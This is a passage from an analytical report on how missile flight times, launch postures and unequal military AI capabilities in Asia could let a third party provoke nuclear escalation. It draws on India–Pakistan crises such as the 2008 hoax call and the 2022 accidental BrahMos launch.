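Leaders could use the time gained from earlier detection to take shelter, contact the other government or check the evidence, rather than to launch. Sharma, the head of Digantara, an Indian company developing satellites for missile detection, argues in The Week's *Seconds matter* (2026) that earlier detection makes restraint more likely. Digantara has a commercial interest in this argument, and the extra 30 to 60 seconds that Mian and colleagues calculated would leave little time for diplomacy. The physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana took the opposite view in *When early warning is no warning* (2004), arguing that early-warning systems in South Asia would have no significant use and would make inadvertent nuclear war more likely.

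### What short flights mean for an instigator

A third party that fakes a missile attack has to keep the deception going until the victim responds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators have a 20% chance of exposing it in each minute. The deception would then have a 51% chance of lasting three minutes but only a 4% chance of lasting 15. Under this assumption, short flight times help the instigator considerably.

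In South Asia, a government that waited after a fake missile warning would learn within a few minutes that the attack was not real, because no missile would land. Faking an attack works only against a state that has decided in advance to fire on warning, so a state's launch policy matters more than missile flight time.

Forged signs that a country is preparing to attack, such as fake images of missile launchers on the move, could be more effective than faking a missile in flight, because they may remain believable for hours. Short flight times also make such forgeries more alarming, because leaders who expect no useful warning of a launch have a reason to act before it happens.

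### Waiting out an attack

A state that gets too little warning to act on can rely on its second-strike capability, as India does in promising massive retaliation. Its leaders then do not have to decide within five minutes, and a false alarm would cause fear and perhaps a higher alert, but not an immediate nuclear launch.

Analysts have long believed that India and Pakistan keep most of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. In India, civilian agencies have reportedly held the warheads while the armed forces held the missiles. Bringing them together would take far longer than a missile flight, which would give officials time to discover a deception. But the movements could also alarm the other side, and a forger could fake evidence of them.

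Distance also affects the decision to use nuclear weapons at all. Chernavskikh and Palayer note in their SIPRI study that a government may hesitate to attack a neighbour with nuclear weapons because fallout could reach its own territory, but that short flight times increase the pressure to retaliate quickly.

These arguments are strong reasons to doubt that, because of five-minute flight times, a single false alarm could start a nuclear war in South Asia. But they depend on forces being able to survive an attack and on warheads not being kept ready to fire, and all four Asian nuclear states have been making at least some of their forces readier.

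### How Asian forces are becoming readier

India now puts newer missiles, such as the Agni-V and Agni-P, in sealed canisters, which protect them and let crews move and fire them quickly. India could store these missiles with the warheads already attached, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. There is less doubt about submarines, because a submarine on a nuclear patrol has to carry complete weapons. India has commissioned at least two that can launch nuclear missiles, INS Arihant and INS Arighaat. They shorten the time India needs for a nuclear reply, but they also make it easier for its leaders to wait, since an attacker would have trouble destroying them.

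Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile weakens the buffer more clearly. According to *Pakistan and the Nasr Missile* (Nayyar and Mian, 2015), Pakistani planners intend to use it for nuclear strikes on advancing Indian armoured forces. Its range of about 60 km corresponds to less than two minutes of unpowered flight. To be useful, it would have to be near the front with its warheads close by, where an Indian advance could overrun it. Commanders would then have less time to wait for orders from the capital, and an outsider who corrupted their information about the battlefield would have fewer people to deceive.

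Pakistan also has Babur cruise missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so Indian officers who detected one in flight could not tell which it carried. Pakistan has been developing a submarine-launched version, and the first of its new Hangor-class submarines entered service in April 2026, according to The Defence Horizon Journal's *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*. As in India, missiles at sea could make a second strike more secure while bringing some warheads closer to use.

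Conventional fighting could further reduce Pakistan's warning time. Ganguly and Warren (2025) expect India to apply a lesson from the fighting of May 2025 and attack Pakistani air defences early in a future conflict. They warn that this may weaken Pakistan's nuclear early warning. If a radar stopped working, Pakistani officers would have to judge whether India had destroyed it to protect its aircraft or to hide incoming missiles. A third party that disabled the radar with a cyberattack could create the same uncertainty.

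China is moving towards what American officials call early-warning counterstrike, which closely resembles launch on warning. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes Chinese infrared satellites that can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the warning. In December 2024 China also launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would need to do in such a counterstrike.

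The Pentagon estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles that it could fire before an incoming strike lands. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026) says the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) draws on Chinese sources to argue that the expansion continues an old practice of matching the arsenal to China's main adversary. Even if Zhang is right, a force that can fire before impact is more exposed to false warnings than one that can only fire afterwards.

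China has more time than India or Pakistan if the attack comes from the continental United States, with about 26 minutes left after the alert. If China's warning system took equally long to report a missile fired from 2,000 km away, nine or ten minutes would remain. It could also be hard to tell who fired a missile from a submarine, because a satellite can locate a launch at sea without identifying the submarine's owner. This resembles the original Cold War fear of an anonymous attack that the victim blames on its main rival. Such an attack would require missile submarines, which are beyond the reach of any militant group.

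China uses both satellites and radars, which offers some protection because an outsider would have to deceive both at once. But both can also mislead their operators at the same time. In January 1968, an American B-52 bomber was assigned to circle above the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and confirm that nobody had attacked it. The bomber crashed near the radar. If the crash had also destroyed the radar, American commanders would have lost both sources of information at once, as they would in a Soviet attack.

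China could also retaliate from submarines instead of firing on warning. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile, probably a JL-2, more than 7,200 km. A missile with that range could reach India, Guam and Hawaii from waters near China, and the Pentagon estimates that China's submarines now carry a longer-range successor. If Chinese leaders trust their submarines to survive an attack, they have less reason to launch their silo missiles before checking a warning.

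North Korea has gone furthest in its public threats. Its September 2022 law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if an attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with advance authority would launch the strike. The threat is meant to deter the United States and South Korea from killing the leadership in a surprise attack.

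The law does not require the attack on the command system to be nuclear, so a third party could trigger the response without a nuclear weapon. If an unidentified hacker cut communications during a crisis, North Korean officers might conclude that a strike on the leadership had begun. Missiles from around Seoul could reach Pyongyang in about five minutes, so the officers might doubt they had time to find another explanation. How closely North Korea would follow the law is unknown, and its leaders have a reason to make the response sound more automatic than it is.

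### Cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons

Cruise missiles fly under power through the atmosphere, so their flight time is distance divided by speed and the formula does not apply. The Defence Horizon Journal gives two to five minutes for India's supersonic BrahMos to reach Pakistani territory and 10 to 15 minutes for Pakistan's subsonic missiles to reach India. At the speeds it cites, a BrahMos travels about 285 km in five minutes, and a subsonic missile travels about 245 km in 15 minutes. At that subsonic speed, a Pakistani cruise missile would need more than 18 minutes to reach New Delhi. The missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, very likely a BrahMos, flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*.

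A slow missile can still leave little warning time. Cruise missiles produce a smaller launch signature than ballistic missiles and are harder to track, as South Asian Voices' *Launching an Expanded Missile Flight Test Notification Regime* explains. A radar 20 metres above the ground can detect a missile flying at 50 metres only when it is within about 48 km. A subsonic missile covers that distance in three minutes and a BrahMos in 50 seconds. Radar aircraft can detect missiles from much farther away, but only if they are in the air and scanning in the right direction.

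Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Ballistic missiles already do this on all but short flights, so hypersonic weapons do not necessarily arrive sooner. Unlike ballistic missiles, they can manoeuvre, and gliding versions stay low for much of the flight. Under the radar geometry that Mian and colleagues used, a radar at the target would first detect a glider at an altitude of 50 km when it was about 530 km away. At 3 km per second, the glider would arrive about three minutes later. A ballistic missile fired from 2,000 km away would rise above the same radar's horizon roughly ten minutes before impact, although only a powerful radar could detect it at that distance.

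Infrared satellites could detect the launch of a hypersonic glider, but the glider can change course afterwards, which leaves its target uncertain. In *The Pentagon's New China Report*, Erickson (2025) writes that the Pentagon believes China has the world's leading hypersonic arsenal. An earlier Pentagon report, also cited by Erickson, suggests that China's DF-27 may have both conventional and nuclear versions. In a war over Taiwan, American officers might have to judge a missile's target and payload at the same time from incomplete evidence.

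Drones usually leave leaders more time. One flying at 180 km an hour would take more than three hours to travel 600 km. Defenders might not notice a small drone until it was close, but few states would mistake it for a nuclear missile. Drones would be useful to a third party mainly because they are cheap and hard to trace. It could use them to damage a radar or command post, and the victim might blame its rival.

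## Unequal AI capabilities and what they change

The rivals in Asia have very unequal access to AI. The United States is ahead of China, China is far ahead of India, and Pakistan and North Korea depend heavily on foreign suppliers. Whether this inequality helps a third party start a war depends on how the weaker and stronger states respond to it.

### Computing capacity

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Analysts roughly measure a country's capacity by counting its chips, converting different types into equivalents of the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. In May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has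 roughly seven times China's computing capacity and that its leading laboratories are six to nine months ahead.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites. They bought satellite images of the campus, in Inner Mongolia, and counted the cooling units, which indicate how much power the computers inside can use. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were operating. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the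 top of the interval is about an eighth.

The gap in chip production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. China makes up part of the difference with foreign chips, some of them smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total.

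India has about 38,000 GPUs and expects another 20,000 soon (Joshi, *AI in Modern Warfare*, 2026). If each of the current GPUs matched an H100, together they would have about half the capacity of the Horinger campus. However, they belong to a national pool that the government offers to start-ups and universities (News On AIR, *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*, 2026), so their number is a poor guide to what the Indian armed forces can use.

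South Korea may soon have much more computing power for AI. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply over 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and several companies. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but exports most of them. North Korea publishes no figures on its computing power.

The sevenfold difference in computing capacity between the United States and China does not make American forces seven times better at finding missiles. Computing capacity matters most for training the largest models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and a program that sorts radar signals can be quite small. Joshi also points out that small models sometimes perform as well as large ones, and that data quality matters.

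### Military systems in use and on paper

Defence budgets are even harder to compare. The US Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. In 2022 India was setting aside 100 crore rupees a year, about $12 million, for military AI projects. The American figure includes whole drones and vessels, whereas India pays for much of its equipment from other budgets, so comparing the two figures greatly overstates the real ratio. China does not publish a comparable figure.

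India set up its main defence AI institutions in 2019, after a task force reported in 2018. The Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, sets policy, and the Defence AI Project Agency promotes adoption. The army acquired its first offensive drone swarm in February 2023, and Joshi reports that the swarm can probably strike at least 50 km inside enemy territory. He also finds that the army, navy and air force have not fully combined their data, which limits what their AI can detect.

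An Indian general told reporters in October 2025 that the army had used 23 applications together during that year's conflict with Pakistan, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*. He also promised a military language model within about six months. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Indian companies were still negotiating with the defence ministry in April 2026 over a 300-crore-rupee centre for military AI. The centre would cost a little over $30 million, which is small by American standards.

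Pakistan's air force announced its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in August 2020. Profit's *PAF establishes center for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into a single picture, among its aims. In February 2026 the air force held Golden Eagle, which Radio Pakistan's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Command* (2026) describes as a two-force exercise focused on "AI-enabled, net-centric operations". Dawn's *PAF successfully completes ‘Golden Eagle’ training exercise* reports that commanders ran it from a new centre in Islamabad. The exercise combined crewed aircraft with strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. These accounts rest on military statements, which do not specify how much of the work AI did or how well it performed.

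| State | In use, or reportedly in use | Announced, exercised or only demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commercial language models in military operations | Funding request for more autonomous systems |
| China | Signs of AI in radars, early-warning platforms and uncrewed submarines | Larger data centers |
| India | 23 linked army applications; a drone swarm | Military language model; new defence AI centre |
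| Pakistan | Turkish and Chinese drones | AI-supported operations in the Golden Eagle exercise |
| South Korea | US-made surveillance drones | Large purchase of Nvidia chips, mainly for civilian use |
| Japan | US-made surveillance drones | SHIELD, a coastal defence of uncrewed aircraft and vessels |
| Taiwan | US-made Altius attack drones | Wider use of AI in air defence |
| North Korea | Little that outsiders can confirm | Attack drones that state media describe as using AI |

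Some drones need a human pilot for almost everything, while others can navigate or recognise targets themselves, so a drone's presence in the middle column does not show how much AI it uses. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, observes that scholars still have a limited understanding of how far different countries have applied AI for military purposes.

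### How suppliers blur the gap

A state can get capabilities from another state that it could not develop itself. Lalwani told a US congressional commission in *The Evolving China-India Military Balance* (2026) that China had moved from background support to "arming, training, and wiring" Pakistan's forces. The head of a research group under India's defence ministry told The Japan Times (2025) that China had helped Pakistan reorganise its radars and adjust its satellite coverage before the fighting of May 2025.

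A senior Indian general claimed that Pakistan also received live data on Indian deployments, according to The Week's *China used India-Pak conflict as 'live lab'* (2025). Pakistan's army chief and Chinese diplomats have denied that China gave direct operational support. In August 2026 Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, called the matter speculation. The Wire reports that he distinguished between servicing Chinese equipment, selling satellite images and secretly sending targeting data. India could not establish whether China had secretly sent targeting data. Diplomacy may have influenced Chauhan's tone, since he spoke shortly before an expected visit by the Chinese president, but the claim remains hard to prove.

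India also relies on foreign suppliers. It has flown Israeli Heron drones for years and in 2024 ordered 31 MQ-9B drones from the United States. Chauhan noted that Russian, French and Israeli technicians may have been supporting their companies' equipment in India, as Chinese technicians did in Pakistan.

A monitoring group of 11 governments reported in May 2025 that Russia had supplied North Korea with air-defence and electronic-warfare equipment, as well as data that helped it improve its missile guidance. This is better evidence of military assistance than of AI transfers, but the assistance could help North Korea build AI-guided weapons, which depend on the same kinds of sensors and test data.

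A weaker country that borrows AI capabilities becomes stronger but less independent. Its supplier may withhold data in a crisis, and the supplier's technicians may know more about the equipment than the officers who use it. An opponent also cannot judge the country's wartime capabilities from its domestic AI industry alone.

### Fear that hidden missiles can be found

Pakistan and North Korea rely partly on mobile missile launchers, which AI-assisted searches could expose. Khan (2026) argues in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that leaders who feel vulnerable may escalate quickly, even when humans keep firm control of nuclear forces.

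India's public claims could add to this fear. The general quoted by ThePrint said models using live and historical data had located guns and missile units near the border with 94% accuracy. Pakistani planners might worry that the models could also find nuclear launchers, though he did not say they could.

Suppose India really had a 94% chance of finding each nuclear launcher, and that each search was independent of the others.

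| Hidden launchers | Average number missed | Chance of finding every one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 50 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 6 | 0.2% |

Even with this generous assumption, India could not count on disarming Pakistan. It would also have to hit each launcher before it moved. Pakistan might still be alarmed, since six surviving launchers out of 100 would have difficulty overcoming Indian missile defences or carrying out its planned strikes. The accuracy figure also leaves out false alarms. A system that flagged 1,000 decoys along with 94 real launchers would be much less useful than one that flagged only the 94.

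Finding bases is easier than following launchers after they leave. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues used commercial satellite images to identify what appear to be newer launchers and related facilities at Pakistani bases (*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*). A launcher is harder to find once it has moved into a tunnel or under trees, and a satellite may not pass over again for hours.

The weaker side can also find missiles. Chauhan acknowledged that Pakistan had detected some movements of India's land-based BrahMos missiles, perhaps through satellites or human spies. India is in turn the weaker side against China. Lalwani cites Pentagon figures that put the number of Chinese missile brigades in the command facing India at four in 2020 and nine in 2025.

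A third party could exploit the fear without faking an attack. For example, it could show Pakistan accurate pictures of Pakistan's own hidden launchers and falsely claim that India had obtained them. Pakistan could verify the pictures but not the claim. It might then move its launchers when India would read the movement as preparation for war.

The best evidence for this mechanism would be a weaker state changing its nuclear posture and citing a rival's AI as the reason. There is no public evidence that Pakistan has done this. Its interest in sea-based weapons predates current AI systems, and India's conventional air power and missile defence give it other reasons to worry. If Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles while India's search systems improved, that would count against the mechanism.

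### Hasty automation by the weaker side

A state that reacts more slowly than its rival may automate its systems before testing them properly. According to Khan, Pakistan's army is investing in AI-supported surveillance, cyber capabilities and drones mainly to counter India's growing technological advantage. A poorly tested air-defence system might mistake a false radar track for an attack, so an outsider able to create such tracks could cause it to fire. Khan does not document any case of Pakistan automating without proper testing.

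Pakistan's programme does not look especially hasty. More than five years passed between the founding of CENTAIC and the Golden Eagle exercise, although secrecy may hide faster work. Pakistan also advocates legally binding limits on autonomous weapons, whereas India prefers voluntary norms. A weaker state has an obvious interest in limiting a competition it expects to lose, but such advocacy is hard to reconcile with a rush to automate everything. Neither government has signalled support for autonomous decisions on nuclear use.

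In the clearest known South Asian accident of this type, the weapon belonged to the stronger side, India. Chauhan said that an Indian loitering munition searching for radars near Sargodha probably failed to find one and came down in the Kirana Hills, an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. He warned that such mistakes could lead to miscalculation. India had more of these weapons to send, so it had more chances for an accident. This suggests the number of autonomous weapons in use may matter more than which side is behind.

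North Korea's law on automatic nuclear retaliation fits the mechanism better, though it may rely on officers rather than AI. Jiang reports a Chinese argument that a no-first-use policy reduces time pressure and simplifies nuclear command.

Test records would be the most useful evidence of whether falling behind a rival leads a weaker state to automate hastily, but armed forces rarely publish them. The case that it does would be strong if the state shortened testing or removed human confirmation after its rival fielded a new system, and weak if it kept the same checks as the gap widened.

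### Dependence on an outsider's word

A government with few satellites and cyber investigators may need a stronger state to tell it who attacked. That state could make a mistake, leave out inconvenient facts or lie. Pakistan is the clearest candidate for such dependence in South Asia. China launched Pakistan's few observation satellites and supplies many of its radars.

One episode from 2025 gives some support to this concern. According to Chauhan, Pakistani briefings placed an Indian aircraft carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its actual position. He suggested that Pakistan had received wrong information or had relied entirely on foreign sources. Chauhan was describing an opponent and did not know which explanation was right. Pakistan may instead have misread good information or deliberately announced a false position.

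Drones also make it harder to identify an attacker. Khan notes that observers can increasingly identify which types of drone a country uses, but that contested or hidden launch sites and proxies obscure who sent them. India's press office, PIB, listed Turkish drones and parts of Chinese missiles among the debris from the 2025 conflict. Such debris shows who made a weapon, but a militant group or another state could use the same commercially available model, and investigators would then need flight data or intercepted communications to identify the operator.

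India's experience shows how quickly a country's dependence on foreign warnings can change, or appear to change. Observers had assumed that an American warning helped Indian troops resist a Chinese advance at Yangtse, on the Himalayan border, in December 2022. Joshi reports that the head of India's Strategic Forces Command, which manages its nuclear weapons, said in February 2026 that the army had used its own predictive AI. If this is correct, India has become less dependent on foreign warnings. But the general had an interest in promoting Indian technology at a national AI summit, and the army could have used both its own AI and an American warning.

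Commercial competition weakens this mechanism because Pakistan can buy satellite images from American as well as Chinese companies, and a forger would have difficulty corrupting both. But buying images takes time, and companies may refuse to sell. The mechanism would be much less plausible if Pakistan had repeatedly checked and rejected Chinese information during crises, and much more plausible if it had moved nuclear forces on an unverified Chinese warning.

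### A stronger third party that deceives both sides

A technically superior state might attempt the double-sided attack that Johnson described, which gives each rival false evidence against the other. It would need access to both sides' information, a convincing forgery and a reason to risk war. AI helps most with the forgery and somewhat with gaining access.

China has more access to Pakistan's systems than to India's. Its companies and technicians support Pakistani equipment, while India has tried to keep Chinese firms out of its telecommunications, data centers and AI. Lalwani attributes India's restrictions to fears of surveillance and disruption. Hackers could partly bypass these restrictions. Agentic Phenomenology's *Hemispherical Stacks* (2026), a second-hand news round-up, describes a China-linked group that entered government and defence networks in several countries, including India,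 Pakistan and Taiwan. If this is accurate, one actor can reach both India and Pakistan. However, spies usually enter such networks to steal information, and planting false evidence is more likely to expose them.

A US congressional commission has also accused China of spreading fabricated battlefield claims about the 2025 conflict to discredit India's French-built Rafale jets and promote its own J-35, according to Arab News' *China ‘leveraged’ May India–Pakistan war to showcase weapons*. The alleged campaign came after the fighting and was apparently meant to sell aircraft. A supplier can profit from distorting the record of a war, but that is a much weaker motive than wanting a nuclear war.

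The United States has more advanced AI than any of the Asian states and has long gathered intelligence on both India and Pakistan, but it has generally used its influence to restrain them. Capability alone is therefore a poor predictor of which state would attempt a catalytic deception.

There is no public case of a state using AI to trick two nuclear rivals into fighting each other. Matching forgeries in Indian and Pakistani networks, with technical evidence of a common source, would change that assessment, as would a captured plan for such a deception. Signs that the two governments routinely compared suspicious evidence would make the scenario less plausible, because the deception fails once they notice that someone is telling them different stories.

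### Can AI reduce the danger?

Some contributors to a 2019 volume of essays on East Asia, which Saalman edited for SIPRI, saw AI as a possible equaliser for weaker states. The most persuasive example is satellite imagery. Cottier and Bye used commercial satellite images to examine one of China's main AI sites, and Kristensen and colleagues can study Pakistani bases the same way. AI lets a small team search more of these images, so a government without its own large satellite fleet could check some of its supplier's claims.

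AI might also improve warning of ordinary military movements. If the Indian account is correct, advance notice helped troops hold their positions at Yangtse, and the clash did not escalate.

Faster debunking is less certain. The Indian Army displayed a deepfake detection system in February 2026, but a display does not show how well the system would work against a skilled forger in a crisis. A correct result from an Indian detector may reassure Indian officials without convincing anyone in Pakistan. Both sides would need tools they trusted, or an outside laboratory acceptable to both.

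Making capabilities more equal could also increase the danger, depending on which capabilities spread. If only India can find its opponent's launchers, Pakistan has reason to fear a first strike, and if Pakistan gains the same ability, India does too. Cheap imagery makes the weaker side less dependent on an outsider but may make both sides' missiles easier to find. AI that helps identify an attacker or protect communications has less of this drawback.

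### Beliefs about a rival's AI

Governments respond to what they think an opponent can do, and they know little about each other's military AI. Jiang warns that overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI could increase the risk of conflict. He cites some experts who think AI favours the attacker so strongly that whoever strikes first will win. A leader who believed this might strike early even if the opponent's systems barely worked.

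CENTAIC is an example of how little information outsiders have. Quwa's *Pakistan Air Force Delves into Artificial Intelligence Development* (2020) reports that the scope of its work was unknown when Pakistan announced it. Zee News' *Operation Sindoor Fallout* reports that in 2025 the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi alleged that China had helped establish CENTAIC and that it connected the Pakistani and Chinese air forces through AI-powered data exchange. His allegation, made in a parliamentary debate, may be true but is weak evidence of a working military network.

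Even basic details of India's AI systems vary between reports. ThePrint wrote that 26 years of historical data had helped the army predict Pakistani military movements, while Business Today described 26 years of weather data that helped with long-range targeting. A Pakistani analyst who relied on the first account would have more reason to worry that India could find Pakistan's hidden launchers than one who relied on the second.

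Such an error could have large consequences. Suppose India could find only 30 of Pakistan's 100 launchers, but Pakistan believed India could find 94. Pakistan would expect only six to stay hidden, when 70 would, and might put more warheads on alert. The opposite error is also dangerous. If India could find 94 launchers but Pakistan believed India could find only 30, Pakistan might take risks in a crisis because it thought its deterrent was safe.

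A third party could plant a false belief of this kind long before a crisis, for instance by forging a test report in which India's system tracked Pakistani missiles almost perfectly. It would not need to break into a nuclear command network or produce a convincing attack warning. India would have trouble correcting the error, because proving that its system performed badly would show Pakistan where it could safely hide its missiles.

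## Evidence from India–Pakistan crises

India and Pakistan have had six serious crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and militants set off five of them. An impostor, a fake news site and an accidental missile launch have also given Pakistani leaders false or alarming signals. These episodes are the closest thing to a real test of catalytic escalation, because in most of them an outsider acted first and a nuclear-armed government had to decide what it meant.

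| Episode | Who acted first | What happened | How long the alarm lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Militants | Attacks on India's parliament and an army camp | About ten months |
| 2008 | An impostor, reportedly a jailed militant | Threatening phone call to Pakistan's president | About 24 hours |
| 2016 | A fake news site | Invented Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan | About a day |
| 2019 | Militants | Bombing of an Indian paramilitary convoy | About two weeks |
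| 2022 | The Indian air force, by accident | Missile landed in Pakistan | Two days until India explained |
| 2025 | Militants | Massacre of tourists in Kashmir | 18 days, including four of fighting |

### Militant attacks in 2001–02 and 2019

On 13 December 2001, five gunmen attacked the Indian parliament and killed nine people. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and accused Pakistan of supporting them. Pakistan denied any part in the attack. Both countries mobilised, and about a million soldiers faced each other for much of 2002. The danger rose again on 14 May, when gunmen killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' relatives, at an army camp in Kaluchak, Jammu.

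American diplomats did much to prevent a war, in the pattern Yusuf calls brokered bargaining. In June, Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, brought India a promise from Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian-held Kashmir. India began withdrawing its troops in October.

Whether this crisis was catalytic depends on who sent the gunmen. If Pakistani officers ordered the attacks, Pakistan was using a proxy and there was no independent third party. If the groups acted alone, they were a third party that brought two nuclear-armed states close to war. There are also many intermediate cases, in which a state trains and shelters a group it does not fully control. India holds Pakistan responsible in all these cases, so a group with Pakistani backing can provoke India against Pakistan even if no one in Islamabad approved the operation.

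The militants could gain from a crisis that stopped short of nuclear war. In December 2001, American and Afghan forces were hunting al-Qaeda near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan, and India's mobilisation led Pakistan to move troops away from that border. This does not prove that the militants planned that result.

The 2019 crisis was shorter and more violent. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. Twelve days later, Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot in Pakistan, the first air strike by one nuclear-armed state on another's territory. Pakistan retaliated with its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. During the fighting, Indian air defenders mistakenly shot down one of their own helicopters. Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March, which let both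 governments claim success and stop fighting.

Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wrote in a 2023 memoir that an Indian official had told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for a strike. Pakistan's army chief denied this and said he believed India was preparing its own. Pompeo recalled that American diplomats needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. The account makes Pompeo look good, but if it is accurate, both governments came to fear a nuclear attack without any forged signal, and would have been inclined to believe one that night.

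### The hoax call of November 2008

The clearest known attempt to deceive nuclear-armed rivals about each other required only a mobile phone. On the evening of 28 November 2008, while Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen were still fighting Indian forces in Mumbai, a man called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. He threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the people behind the attack.

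The president's staff should have taken the caller's number, consulted the foreign ministry and called back. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, reported that they skipped these steps because of the tension over Mumbai. Pakistan put its air force on highest alert, and fighters patrolled with live ammunition. Officials told journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical. One said Pakistan might move tens of thousands of soldiers from the Afghan border to the Indian one. That would have helped militants near Afghanistan, much as the mobilisation of 2001 had. A diplomat with knowledge of the call confirmed the newspaper's account to Reuters, according to RFE/RL.

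A third party also corrected the error. Pakistani officials alerted Washington, and Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, phoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her he had not called Zardari. His only conversation had been a cordial one with Pakistan's foreign minister, who confirmed this. By late the following evening the alarm had subsided.

Identifying the caller took much longer. More than a week later, Pakistan's information minister still said the call had come from "a verified official phone number" at India's foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). A year after the crisis, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that Pakistani investigators said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held in a Pakistani prison over the murder of the American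 journalist Daniel Pearl. He had allegedly used a smuggled phone with a British SIM card.

According to the investigators, Sheikh first called Mukherjee's office and claimed to be Zardari. Indian officials promised the minister would call back and began checking, which would explain why Pakistan recorded a call from Delhi. Sheikh then called Zardari and Pakistan's army chief. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him.

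If this account is right, one prisoner tried to deceive three governments in a single night and came close to the double-sided attack that Johnson later described. The Indian and American checks worked, but Pakistan's failed, and that was enough to put armed aircraft in the air. But the evidence is weaker than the account's detail suggests. The investigators were anonymous, and they said they had solved the case within hours, which is hard to reconcile with a minister blaming India more than a week later. Pakistan's military spokesman also did not believe that Sheikh had reached the army chief.

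A cloned voice might have helped Sheikh with an official who knew Mukherjee well. Rice exposed the hoax through a return call to a number already known to be genuine, and a cloned voice would not have defeated that check. To overcome it, an impostor would have to take over the telephone line or deceive the people at both ends. Pakistan tightened its procedures for such calls afterwards.

### A false story and a real missile

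In December 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious, as the Modern War Institute recounts. The article attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had stopped being Israel's defence minister seven months earlier, so an assistant could have found that the story was false in minutes.

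The incident is good evidence that a crude forgery can prompt a minister to issue a nuclear warning, but poor evidence that one can start a war. Asif posted a message but ordered no military action, Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis, and Israel knew it had made no threat. The same story about India, published a day after a massacre in Kashmir, would have been harder to dismiss.

On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistani officers tracked the missile but could not tell what it carried. It flew for less than seven minutes, so political leaders had almost no time to confer.

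India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. It later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which India refused. Pakistan also questioned whether the Indian armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to strike back but did not fire it because something about the Indian launch seemed wrong.

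India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 involved no outsider and escalated no further. Pakistan could wait before responding because relations were calm, only one missile had come, and it had done little damage. These conditions would not hold during a war. If a hacker had caused the same launch on the night of 9 May 2025, when Indian missiles were hitting Pakistani air bases, it would have been one attack among many, and there would have been little reason to suspect an accident.

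### How the May 2025 conflict began

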